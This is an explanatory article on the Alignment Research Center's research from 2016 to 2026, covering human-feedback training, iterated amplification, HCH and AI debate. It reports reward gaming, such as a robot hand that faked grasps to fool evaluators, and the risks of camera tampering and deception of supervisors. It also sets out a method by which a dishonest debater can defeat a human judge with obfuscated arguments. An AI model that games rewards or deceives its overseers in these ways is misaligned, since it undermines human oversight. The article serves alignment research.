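# From iterated amplification to eliciting latent knowledge: the research choices of the Alignment Research Center

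## The people, the organizations and the problem they shared

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their builders and users intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit that works on aligning future systems, which may be far more capable than today's. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, founded ARC in 2021 after leading alignment research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Between 2016 and 2026 he and a handful of colleagues proposed a series of alignment methods, found serious faults in several, and moved on to others.

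Most of these moves came with a *difficulty judgment*, a researcher's stated belief about how hard some part of alignment is, or how likely a method is to fail, given as a reason for choosing a line of work. Christiano has published many of his, often with a percentage, so readers can check whether they supported his choices.

Christiano earned a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of what algorithms can learn from data, and worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, and that September the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, put him on its board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he had joined the boards of both the non-profit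 and the company, but the Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

Five other people come up repeatedly. Geoffrey Irving worked on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and had co-founded a research organization named Resolution by the time of his interview with Tom Reed. Beth Barnes tested debate at OpenAI, according to Filan's 2024 interview with her, and now runs METR, which began as ARC's evaluations team. Mark Xu was a researcher at ARC. Ajeya Cotra held several roles at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving before joining METR's technical staff, according to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*. Jacob Hilton worked on human feedback at OpenAI and was ARC's executive director before Christiano returned. MATS's *Jacob Hilton* still lists him in that post.

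Christiano, Irving, Barnes and Hilton all worked at OpenAI, and Christiano has been a board member of METR and a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Because they belong to such a small circle, their agreement about a problem's difficulty is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

### Training by human feedback

A neural network is a very long calculation made of simple steps, such as multiplying, adding and setting negative results to zero. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and the largest networks have trillions of them. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is noise. Developers choose a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. For a language model, the usual loss depends on the probability the network gave to the word that came next. The loss is near zero when the network gave that word almost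 all the probability, and large when it gave it almost none.

Calculus gives, for each weight, the direction in which a tiny change would lower the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in that direction, takes fresh examples and repeats the step a great many times. In symbols, each step is

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Developers pick the data, the loss and the layout of the network, and the search returns a set of weights that scores well, with no explanation of why it does.

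Predicting text is easy to score in this way. Helpfulness is not, because no formula measures it, and so developers turn to people's judgments. Christiano led the research for *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), according to METR's *Paul Christiano*, and that work established the recipe. The researchers showed people two short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, gave each clip a score r, and gradient descent fitted the scores to people's choices by the rule

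probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give even odds that a person will prefer either clip. A lead of one point gives A about a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then pushed the robot's own network towards behaviour with high scores, while people kept comparing new clips. About 900 comparisons taught a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in code. Developers of language models use the same method with pairs of written answers instead of clips, and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

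The weakness showed up in the same project, when the researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to be grasping from the viewer's angle. The people comparing clips preferred what looked like success, and the reward model reproduced that preference.

This trick was easy to fix, since a person who suspects it can look from another side, but the problem gets harder as the system improves. These researchers say a network "knows" a fact when its internal calculation contains the information and uses it to make predictions. A very capable network may know a great deal that its supervisors can't check. Christiano has used the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics no human can follow. The supervisors can approve the design and see what happens,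 or they can refuse everything they don't understand and permanently give up a large range of useful things the AI could do. ARC's best-known example, a system that tampers with the cameras its supervisors rely on, poses the same problem.

Human feedback therefore selects for work that looks good to people, given what they can see. For simple tasks, this is nearly the same as good work. When people can't check the work, it can look good without being good, and gradient descent then favours what looks good. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), researcher Mike Winer warns that training has heavily optimized a model's weights "to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us". The first claim follows from how the training works, but the second is a conjecture about what very capable networks will be like. Much of the disagreement in the field is about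 how likely that conjecture is to be true.

Christiano distinguishes this problem from ordinary incompetence. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, he defined an *intent aligned* system as one that is trying to do what its user wants. Whether a system meets this definition doesn't depend on how capable it is. In his 2020 talk *Current work in AI alignment*, he argued that competence may well improve with time, but that the alignment problem will probably persist in more sophisticated systems.

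His picture of failure is also less dramatic than the usual one. He asked Filan to imagine a world in which machines do nearly all the important thinking, as if every living person had ten bad employees. People would understand less and less of what was happening, and by the time they objected, they would have nobody else to give the work to. He thought that if people pushed back hard, the result could look more like violent conflict.

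### Why a safe method also has to be cheap

As early as November 2016, Christiano objected on economic grounds to the obvious solution, which is to restrict capable systems and approve only what people can check. Even if every developer agreed to this, anyone who quietly broke the agreement would gain an advantage. If unrestricted systems were much more powerful, even a few defectors might overtake the honest majority. The agreement would therefore have to hold everywhere for as long as the gap in power lasted.

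This led him to require that aligned systems be *competitive*, a requirement that runs through all the later work. An aligned system is competitive if it costs little more, and performs little worse, than the unaligned system it replaces. The extra cost is called the "alignment tax". Christiano's 2020 talk described two ways to lower it: design algorithms that are easier to align from the start, or find a way to turn an existing algorithm into an aligned version of itself. A developer who cares a little about alignment would adopt a method that adds 1 percent to costs, but getting developers to adopt one that multiplies costs by a hundred would take something like a treaty. A company under commercial pressure may not use such an expensive method, however well it works.

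Christiano's second argument for the demand was that a strict standard makes it harder for researchers to look at a vague future and decide too readily that things will probably be fine.

This demand rules out methods that would be good enough in a world able to slow down. How much that matters depends on how hard it is to coordinate a slowdown, and these researchers don't all see coordination as hopeless. Irving, speaking to Reed, called a slowdown hard but guessed that fewer than ten people in the world could bring one about if they all agreed. If he is right, a slow and costly method might still be useful. Christiano's programme tries to avoid relying on a slowdown. In 2026 Winer still listed a "manageable alignment tax" among the things ARC's hoped-for method should deliver.

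The researchers also had to decide how reliable a method must be. They could aim for the worst case and look for training methods for which, whatever networks turn out to learn, nobody can tell a plausible story of *egregious misalignment*. Christiano uses this term for an AI that strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. Or they could aim for the typical case and look for methods that work on the networks that training usually produces, accepting that someone might construct an exception.

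The worst-case aim lets researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reject most ideas on paper without building anything, so they can consider many ideas quickly. But ARC acknowledges that it may miss methods that work only because real networks have some helpful structure. ARC's recent work partly departs from this aim, since Winer states the work's central conjecture as holding on average over networks with random weights.

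### The steps, 2016 to 2026

Christiano announced ARC on 27 April 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. Later that year, he, Cotra and Xu published the group's first big report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. After that, the work grew more mathematical, and ARC's evaluations team became a separate organization.

| Date | Step | Where |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Christiano argues that alignment research can start from existing machine-learning methods; iterated amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a human helped by copies of that model, takes shape around this time | Before OpenAI |
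| 2017 | Training by human feedback | OpenAI, with DeepMind |
| 2018 | Papers on debate and on iterated amplification | OpenAI |
| 2020 | Experiments with human judges expose a weak point in debate | OpenAI |
| 2020–2021 | Christiano turns to worst-case theory and to imitative generalization, a search for knowledge that humans can use to predict the data themselves | OpenAI, then ARC |
| April 2021 | Christiano announces ARC | ARC |
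| December 2021 | Report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows | ARC |
| January–March 2022 | Prize contest for ELK proposals; ARC awards $274,000 | ARC |
| 2022 | Barnes starts the evaluations team; ARC publishes its first paper on heuristic explanations, accounts of a network's structure that predict its behaviour without the certainty of a proof | ARC |
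| December 2023 | The evaluations team becomes METR, a separate non-profit | METR |
| 2024 | Christiano works at the US AI Safety Institute; ARC applies its ideas to rare, catastrophic outputs | US government; ARC |
| 2025 | ARC adopts the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that calculation from the weights can estimate a typical network's behaviour at least as well as running it on samples | ARC |
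| 2026 | ARC opens a public contest in such estimates; Christiano returns as executive director and joins the OpenAI Foundation's board | ARC; OpenAI Foundation |

### How to judge each step

For every row of that table, we need to establish what the researchers called hard and when they said it, what odds they gave, what other reasons they had, and whether later evidence supported their judgment. The date matters because people remember their reasons selectively, so a judgment that someone published before choosing a project is better evidence of why they chose it than an explanation from five years later.

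Odds need care because the numbers refer to different events. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. That figure is an average over worlds where alignment succeeds and worlds where it fails. It isn't the chance that any particular method breaks, and it says nothing about whether a particular project will help. (If alignment failed as badly as possible, he added, the loss would be close to total.)

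A new alignment project matters if the methods other people are already working on fail and the project produces a working substitute in time. If p is the chance that those methods fail, and q is the chance that the project then succeeds, it matters in about p × q of possible futures. With p at one half and q at one tenth, that is one in twenty. Pessimism about alignment raises p, but it often lowers q as well, since whatever defeats the standard methods may defeat the substitute. So believing that alignment is very hard is never enough to justify a project without some reason to think that its approach gets around the difficulty.

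Other reasons for choosing a project can matter as much as difficulty. The project may need few resources to start, have few others working on it, or suit the people available. ARC's remark that ideas on paper are quick to reject is one such reason. It concerns the speed of research and would hold even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

Later evidence is the hardest part to apply, because most of these judgments concern systems more capable than any that existed when the researchers made them. ARC expects that current techniques would lead to severe misalignment if developers scaled them up far enough, but adds that practitioners may adapt in time. Some later events fit this expectation. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes cases in which models learned to exploit flaws in their reward during commercial training, and this training also made them egregiously misaligned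 more broadly. But the paper regards these cases as the easy version of the problem, and holds that the reasons to expect real difficulty have not yet come into play. Such cases confirm that human feedback and related methods go wrong in roughly the way Christiano feared. They are much weaker evidence on whether the ordinary repairs will stop working, which is the claim most of ARC's choices depend on.

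## Iterated amplification, 2016 to 2018

In November 2016 Christiano published a case for working on *prosaic* alignment, his term for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) built with methods much like those developers already had, without any new idea about how intelligence works. AGI is a system that can match people at nearly every kind of thinking. Christiano put the chance of building it this way above 10 percent. He pointed out that for thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well against programs based on attempts to work out how to think.

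Although this case had only a 10 percent chance or so, he argued that it was worth working on, mainly because research could begin at once. The alignment ideas of the time hardly depended on unknown details such as the layout of a future network. He also argued that if the most likely design had a one in four chance of being right, researchers could assume it, and knowing the true design in advance would make their work at most four times as productive. He guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times more if powerful AI arrived within fifteen years, and an early arrival made existing methods a more likely route to it.

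Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of advanced AI, thought that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody could be confident of this, since it means ruling out every way that anyone might solve the problem. He added that strong evidence of infeasibility would be valuable, because it might persuade developers to coordinate or to build AI differently. He gave no odds that the research would succeed, and his claim that even failure would be useful is a weak point in the argument, since almost any theoretical project could claim the same. His guess about methods has held up better, since the strongest systems of 2026 are still neural networks that developers train by prediction and reward, on a far larger scale.

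### Copying a human who has help

A developer can train a system to copy what a skilled person would do. This keeps its behaviour within the range of what people do, but also limits it to roughly human level. Training for results does not have this limit, but it brings back the problem of scoring goals that no formula measures. Christiano wanted a system that could exceed human level while still learning from human judgment at every step.

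The central idea, which he set out in October 2016, was to combine many calls to a weak system into a stronger one. Suppose a model can't work out whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person can still find out by asking it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concluding that sugar is about six times as soluble.

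Iterated amplification turns this into a training loop:

1. *Amplify.* A human, H, takes a question, breaks it into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the current model X, and combines the replies into an answer.
2. *Distil.* Gradient descent trains a new model to produce that answer from the question alone, with no human and no smaller questions.
3. *Repeat.* The new model takes the place of X, and the human tackles harder questions with its help.

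In symbols, each round is

new X = Distil(Amplify(H, X))

Amplification is slow because it takes a person's time and several calls to the model. Distillation trains a single fast model to imitate the amplified system, so the next round can start with a more capable model.

Suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time. In the first round, the person answers questions such as 3 + 5 without help, and the model learns to add two numbers. In the second, the person splits four numbers evenly between two copies of the model and adds their replies, so the model learns to add four. In the third, the person splits eight numbers the same way and again adds the two replies, so the model learns to add eight, though the person has never added more than two at a time.

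Errors accumulate as ability grows. Summing a list of eight numbers takes seven additions, four in the bottom layer, two in the middle and one at the top. If each addition independently has a 99 percent chance of being correct, and any error makes the total wrong, the probability of a correct total is 0.99⁷, or about 93 percent. Ten rounds would extend this to lists of 1,024 numbers, which take 1,023 additions. At the same accuracy, the chance of a correct total falls to about 1 in 29,000.

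Checking can greatly reduce errors. If the person asks three copies for every sum and takes the majority answer, the error rate for each addition drops from 1 percent to about 0.03 percent, and the total for eight numbers is right about 99.8 percent of the time. But this works only if the copies make different mistakes, and copies of one model often make the same one. Distillation can also reduce random errors, because a network tends to learn the pattern that most of its examples share, but for the same reason the next model inherits consistent mistakes.

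### Humans consulting humans

Christiano had described the ideal end point of this process in January 2016. He imagined a man named Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had such a machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. This arrangement is called *HCH*, for "Humans Consulting HCH". If each Hugh asks ten questions and the consultations run six levels below the first Hugh, the answer draws on 1,111,111 people, each of whom needs to do only a short piece of work.

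Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what the person would conclude after enough thought. He didn't know whether a practical version would be capable or aligned. A version that predicts what each Hugh would say can't be more capable than the algorithm that makes the predictions, and his intuition was that it would probably be less capable. If so, a developer could get better performance by training the same algorithm directly for results, and the method would fail his demand that aligned systems be competitive. He suspected that a version that learns to maximize a human's approval could be competitive. He also thought that a Hugh who refuses to act on ideas he doesn't understand is safer but less capable.

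In October 2016 Christiano posed a harder test. A group of people who have never encountered calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each person works for only a day. None of them can understand the theory in that time, so the understanding has to be spread over many people, who must still produce sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano wrote that this sounded like a hard problem.

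At that point, he wrote that amplification seemed less tractable than his other research problems and that he doubted it was a good direction for machine-learning researchers. He thought "good enough" solutions might already exist, but also that the problem might turn out to be the original alignment problem restated. He still saw a case for amplification because he knew of no better way to specify what a powerful system should aim for. The main alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. He thought it left hard philosophical problems open and would probably need something like amplification anyway. Amplification also had the advantages that researchers would already have a slightly weaker aligned system to build on and that the amplifying step could be extremely inefficient.

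A year later, Christiano found a practical reason for optimism in AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by a similar loop. A network suggested moves, a slow search used the network many times to find better ones, and training then taught the network to predict the search's choices. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano noted that researchers could test candidate methods immediately by building them into this design. If powerful AI happened to look like AlphaGo Zero, he wrote, this might get people "much of the way to an aligned AI". But AlphaGo Zero had an outside check that amplification lacks, because the rules of Go determine who won. In amplification, the only standard for a good answer is the way the human puts the pieces together.

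### The 2018 experiments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested whether such a loop would train at all. It used five small computing problems, in each of which the model receives a block of facts and answers questions about them. In one, the facts describe a shuffle of 64 items, and the question is where a given item lands after the shuffle is repeated many times. To find where it lands after 32 repetitions, one can ask where it lands after 16, then ask where an item in that position lands after 16 more.

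| Task | Question | How to split it | Demonstrations of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after up to 63 shuffles? | Follow it through half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a chain of 64 definitions? | Find the two variables it depends on, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the values that match a pattern with gaps add up to? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
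| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network of one-way links? | Find the first stop on the way, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Union find | What label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |

A hand-written program played the part of the human. To call on it as rarely as possible, the researchers trained a second network, H′, to copy its decisions about how to split a question and how to combine the replies. Four processes ran at the same time:

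- The program answered sample questions with the model's help, and the system recorded every step.
- H′ learned to predict the program's steps from those records.
- H′ and the model answered many more questions without the program.
- The model learned to give those answers directly.

At first the model answered at random, so it could learn only from questions that could be answered without its help. Once it had learned those, its answers could help with the next layer of questions. The problems started at size 8 and grew whenever the model matched at least 85 percent of its training answers, up to size 64.

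The researchers compared the loop with ordinary supervised learning, in which a network trains on the correct answers. Amplification reached similar accuracy on all five tasks without being given those answers. At worst it needed modestly more training steps, and it used about twice as much computing per question because it had to work out its own training answers. Supervised learning took tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification took only thousands or tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, because splitting a problem is easier to learn than solving it.

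Accuracy fell with depth, as in the addition example. The model was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it copied. The amplified system needed several correct replies at once, so it was slightly less accurate on questions at each level than the model was on questions one level below. But the losses stayed small enough for training to succeed. Errors could have compounded, because training had no outside score and its target moved as the model improved. Averaging the assistant's weights over the previous thousand training batches seemed to help keep training stable.

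These results are evidence only about the training procedure. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments did not show whether people can split interesting real tasks into parts. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as in its "very early stages" and explained that using an actual human would have added complications. Each of the five problems also has a known solution and an exact rule for splitting it, and few important questions have either.

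### Can people split real work?

The researchers thought that people could probably use copies of a model to do better than a single copy. In their example, a person compares two designs for a public transit system. Copies of the model estimate each design's costs, look for risks and work out which passengers it would serve badly, and the person decides how to weigh the findings. The copies don't have to work together efficiently. If ten of them do only 10 percent better than one, the next model can still learn something from the group. The copies can also work one after another, and nobody has to manage careers or rivalries among them. Companies of ordinary people routinely do better than any one member without these advantages.

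That comparison with companies supports a weaker claim than amplification needs. A company's engineers spend years learning their trade, and they share an office, a history and a rough idea of the whole project. Each person in Christiano's scheme works for perhaps a day on a fragment of the task.

Ought, a non-profit research group, tried to test the assumption on people. In one of its experiments, participants took turns at a programming problem, each working for ten minutes and then leaving notes for the next person. This isolates the hard part of the general relativity example, which is whether people can still reach an understanding when the work is split into short pieces. A practical drawback is that participants spend much of each turn reading the notes. The experiments were too limited to show how well such teams could do on harder work.

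In 2021, OpenAI tested task splitting on a realistic problem, summarizing whole books. A language model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, repeating the process until it had covered the full book. People could judge each step quickly without reading the book, which is how amplification is meant to reduce human effort. The model produced sensible summaries, but they matched human-written ones for only about 5 percent of books. Books are unusually easy to split because they are already divided into passages. Even so, a detail that looks trivial in an early chapter may decide the ending, and whoever summarizes that chapter cannot know this.

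### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had written out his doubts in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* in March 2018, seven months before the experiments appeared. The text includes Christiano's replies between paragraphs, so the two positions are easy to compare.

Yudkowsky first argued that a system made of well-meaning parts may not itself be well-meaning. He used the philosopher John Searle's story of an English speaker who follows rules for handling Chinese symbols. The arrangement can hold a conversation in Chinese, but the person understands none of it and can't use it to order the dinner they want. Similarly, thousands of decent people who each handle one fragment of a plan can't steer the plan if nobody sees what it does. Christiano agreed, but he based his hope on the narrower claim that misalignment comes from particular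 optimization pressures. He wanted to start with weak agents free of such pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat.

Yudkowsky doubted that this was possible for anything difficult. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and disappear at the end of it. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the loss changes. He thought they could do it only by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger intelligence whose goals they couldn't check. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about whether people can break thinking into parts, and proposed settling it by experiment on simpler tasks. He had recognized the difficulty early, since the textbook puzzle he posed in 2016 was almost the same challenge. Language models can now do research that would once have seemed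 far out of reach, but they learned mostly from human writing and from rewards, so their success doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question about the workers.

They also argued over imitation. Yudkowsky thought the best thing about the proposal was that a perfect copy of a good person would be as trustworthy as the person. Ordinary training has no such guarantee. For instance, a test can show that a program solves a Rubik's Cube but could miss that it also uses the computer's memory to send out radio signals. But he believed that a system able to copy a person so exactly would already be dangerously powerful, and that an inexact copy might not be as trustworthy. Later language models are partial evidence against the first claim, since they were passable at imitating human conversation well before they were superhuman at most other work. Their copies are inexact, though, so the second worry remains.

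Christiano conceded that perfect imitation was implausible but said his plan didn't depend on it. The plan relied on two further techniques, neither of which existed. One was *informed oversight*, in which a smarter system inspects a weaker one's thinking closely enough to notice harmful side effects. The other was a way to make a model reliable even in rare, unfavourable situations. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible.

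Yudkowsky recalled an earlier suggestion of Christiano's for getting honest predictions out of untrustworthy systems. Developers would train a million varied predictors in the hope that at least one was honest, and check against a real person wherever they disagreed. Christiano said that he had since grown pessimistic about this approach and that a slowdown of a million times was out of the question. He thought that an approach with even a tenfold slowdown was almost totally doomed. He therefore held amplification to a much stricter standard than Yudkowsky, who had asked for a limit nearer twentyfold.

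Yudkowsky concluded that amplification couldn't produce an aligned powerful AI unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano accepted that nearly all the difficulties Yudkowsky listed were real, but disagreed about how hard they were. He compared amplification with MIRI's own theoretical work, which he thought would run into most of the same problems later, and he reported steady progress. That comparison is a sensible reason to choose a project, but the case for amplification in March 2018 depended on two further methods that nobody had yet worked out, and the toy experiments that October tested neither.

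### How Christiano's confidence changed

The fullest account of Christiano's changing views comes from 2021. In the comments on his *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked why he had moved on from amplification when people had raised a similar objection years earlier. Their example was translation between two languages by people who each know only one, where no obvious way of dividing the work supplies the missing knowledge.

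Christiano said his optimism may have peaked while he was writing a post about an early version of the method, which he called ALBA. By the time he finished the post, he already had a story about how the method could fail. Until the middle of 2017 he still thought it plausible that something like amplification would work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental extra ingredients. He never put a percentage on any of these views.

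Part of the change was a clearer view of what safety required. In 2016 he had only a vague idea of informed oversight, and he had to work through many examples before he felt sure which parts were necessary. He had also hoped that learning could happen inside the tree of human consultations, but came to doubt it because some of what a model learns from data may not divide into parts that assistants can handle. A move towards applied work in 2016 slowed his thinking about theory. Many people he knew considered that move unreasonable given how much was still uncertain.

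The published record broadly agrees with Christiano's recollection. In October 2017 he hoped the method would get "much of the way", which left room for missing pieces, and in March 2018 he named two of them to Yudkowsky. The October 2018 paper discussed how people might split real tasks but left out informed oversight, so someone who read only the paper would have thought the method closer to complete than Christiano did. He has since written that his public explanations lagged behind his thinking.

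Christiano told Shah that he had left theory for a time to help get applied work going, so he did not return to it out of disappointment with the toy experiments. During 2018 he discussed the missing ingredients mostly with Geoffrey Irving, who was never as worried about them, partly because Irving wanted a method good enough to work in practice while Christiano was thinking about the worst case.

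## Debate, and the experiments that exposed its weak point

Amplification depends on a person who can split a hard question into useful smaller ones. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei gave that job to AI systems that compete before a human judge. They came up with the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

Two AI systems each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so training rewards each for finding faults in what the other says. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, developers can use the answer without running the debate.

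In one of the paper's examples, two debaters argue over where someone should go on vacation, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The possible points and replies form a huge tree, but a debate follows a single path through it, which the debaters choose. If a strong opponent picks the branch most likely to defeat an answer and the answer survives, that is evidence that it would also survive the branches nobody explored. Similarly, a novice who couldn't evaluate one professional move in Go can watch two professionals finish a game and count the score.

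The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues called this an empirical question and did not estimate how likely it was to be true. They also had practical reasons for choosing debate. It does not restrict the design of the networks, which might keep it competitive, and it could build on the self-play training that had already worked for Go and chess.

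### What a weak judge could settle in theory

Computer scientists sort problems by the resources needed to solve them. P contains the problems an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a proof that an algorithm can check that quickly, even if finding the proof takes far longer. A sudoku grid, for example, can be hard to fill in but is easy to check. PSPACE contains the problems an algorithm can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

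Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm, H. If H answers a question q alone, the method covers P. If an AI system proposes an x for H to check, the method covers NP. Ordinary reinforcement learning works like this, because people can reward results they could not have produced. In a debate, a second system replies with y, and the first one wins only if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts

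Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. The researchers presented the result as an analogy and didn't expect real networks to reach that limit.

Counting primes shows how a judge can settle a claim about many numbers without checking each one. There are 78,498 primes below a million. If a debater claims 78,499, the rules require it to also say how many lie below 500,000. If it truthfully says 41,538, it is claiming 36,961 for the upper half, which is one too many, and its opponent challenges that count. The debater must then split the upper half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 halvings, one number is left, which the debater says is prime and its opponent says is not. The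 judge settles the claim by doing a few sums and testing that number.

### Six pixels

Language models in 2018 couldn't argue well in ordinary sentences, so the first experiment used small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from a few bright pixels chosen at random. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, which then chose whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better.

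| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the researchers ran separate games for all nine false digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. Commitment matters because it stops a liar from adapting its claim to whatever the honest debater has just shown. Most of the successful lies were claims that the image showed an 8 or a 9. The researchers attributed this to a rule that let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so a debater couldn't refute an 8 by pointing to a dark spot where the 8 should have a stroke.

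The result shows that a debater arguing for the truth can choose evidence better than chance, even against a liar who is also choosing evidence. It is only weak evidence about arguments in words, because neither debater could lie about a pixel. The researchers used a search program that ran 10,000 trial games per move instead of trained debaters, so it remained unclear whether training would produce such good play. They also tried a version with people, in which two debaters argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. Lying proved extremely difficult, but these games were informal.

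The paper listed many worries about debate, including that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and that a debate about a long proof might depend on words the judge has never seen. The researchers also admitted that training a superhuman system to be convincing "sounds dangerous".

### Barnes's experiments with people

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported the results of experiments in which both the debaters and the judges were human. The debaters argued about physics problems, such as how a ball on a string moves, and one of them defended a wrong answer. To find judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics, the researchers accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

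Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop each one. To stop debaters from dodging questions, they made both sides state explicit claims and then argue over one of them. To stop debaters from using vague words and picking a convenient meaning later, they added cross-examination, in which an opponent can question a saved copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement. The copy doesn't know where the debate went next, so it can't adjust its answers to fit. The debaters in these experiments were people, who can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

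The researchers had no fix for what they called *obfuscated arguments*. In these, a dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion, and both debaters know it contains a mistake, but neither can find it. The opponent can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which an opponent could also say of a long argument that is entirely correct.

Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for building such arguments in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F. The debater picks an unrelated statement A that, as far as either side can tell, is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true. Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is wrong, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Neither side knows which, because neither knows whether A is true. The debater can defend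 each claim in the same way, using another statement that is as likely to be true as false. After seven rounds there are 128 small claims, and exactly one is false.

### One wrong step in a hundred

If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the judge sees a sound step, just as they would if the whole argument were sound. After seeing one sound step, a judge who initially gave the argument a 50 percent chance of being sound should raise that to only 50.25 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of finding the mistake, the judge would need to check 90 different steps. Debate was supposed to avoid this work by having the opponent point to the bad step.

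Judges make mistakes too. If a judge wrongly rejects 2 percent of sound steps and misses 2 percent of bad ones, a fully sound argument fails the check 2 percent of the time and the flawed one about 3 percent. In some of the physics debates, the right side could win only if the judge was at least 99 percent confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

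A patient judge could read an argument of 100 steps. The problem arises with arguments of billions of steps, which debate was meant to help people judge. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a debate only if a random search would find the flaws, either because the argument is short compared with the computing used in training or because its conclusion would hold despite a few mistakes. They had hoped that debate with cross-examination could reach NEXP, a complexity class that includes problems with exponentially long proofs. They found that if the debaters have realistic computing power, it reaches only MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may use random choices. Amplification has a corresponding problem, because a person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer.

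The evidence for this was partly mathematical and partly informal. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. Their logic recipe doesn't depend on such tests. They were still uncertain how often trained AI debaters would find this strategy, and whether a judge could learn to recognize it.

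### Protocols that avoid the problem

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, which no longer splits claims. The debater must write out the complete argument in a form that people can check, and an honest debater with realistic computing power can then always win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate the drawback in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with the example of a large software change. The system that wrote it would have to document how and why every part works, fully enough to answer any criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version people can check may be far longer than the system's own reasoning. If its length grew with the square of the original, a million steps would become a trillion.

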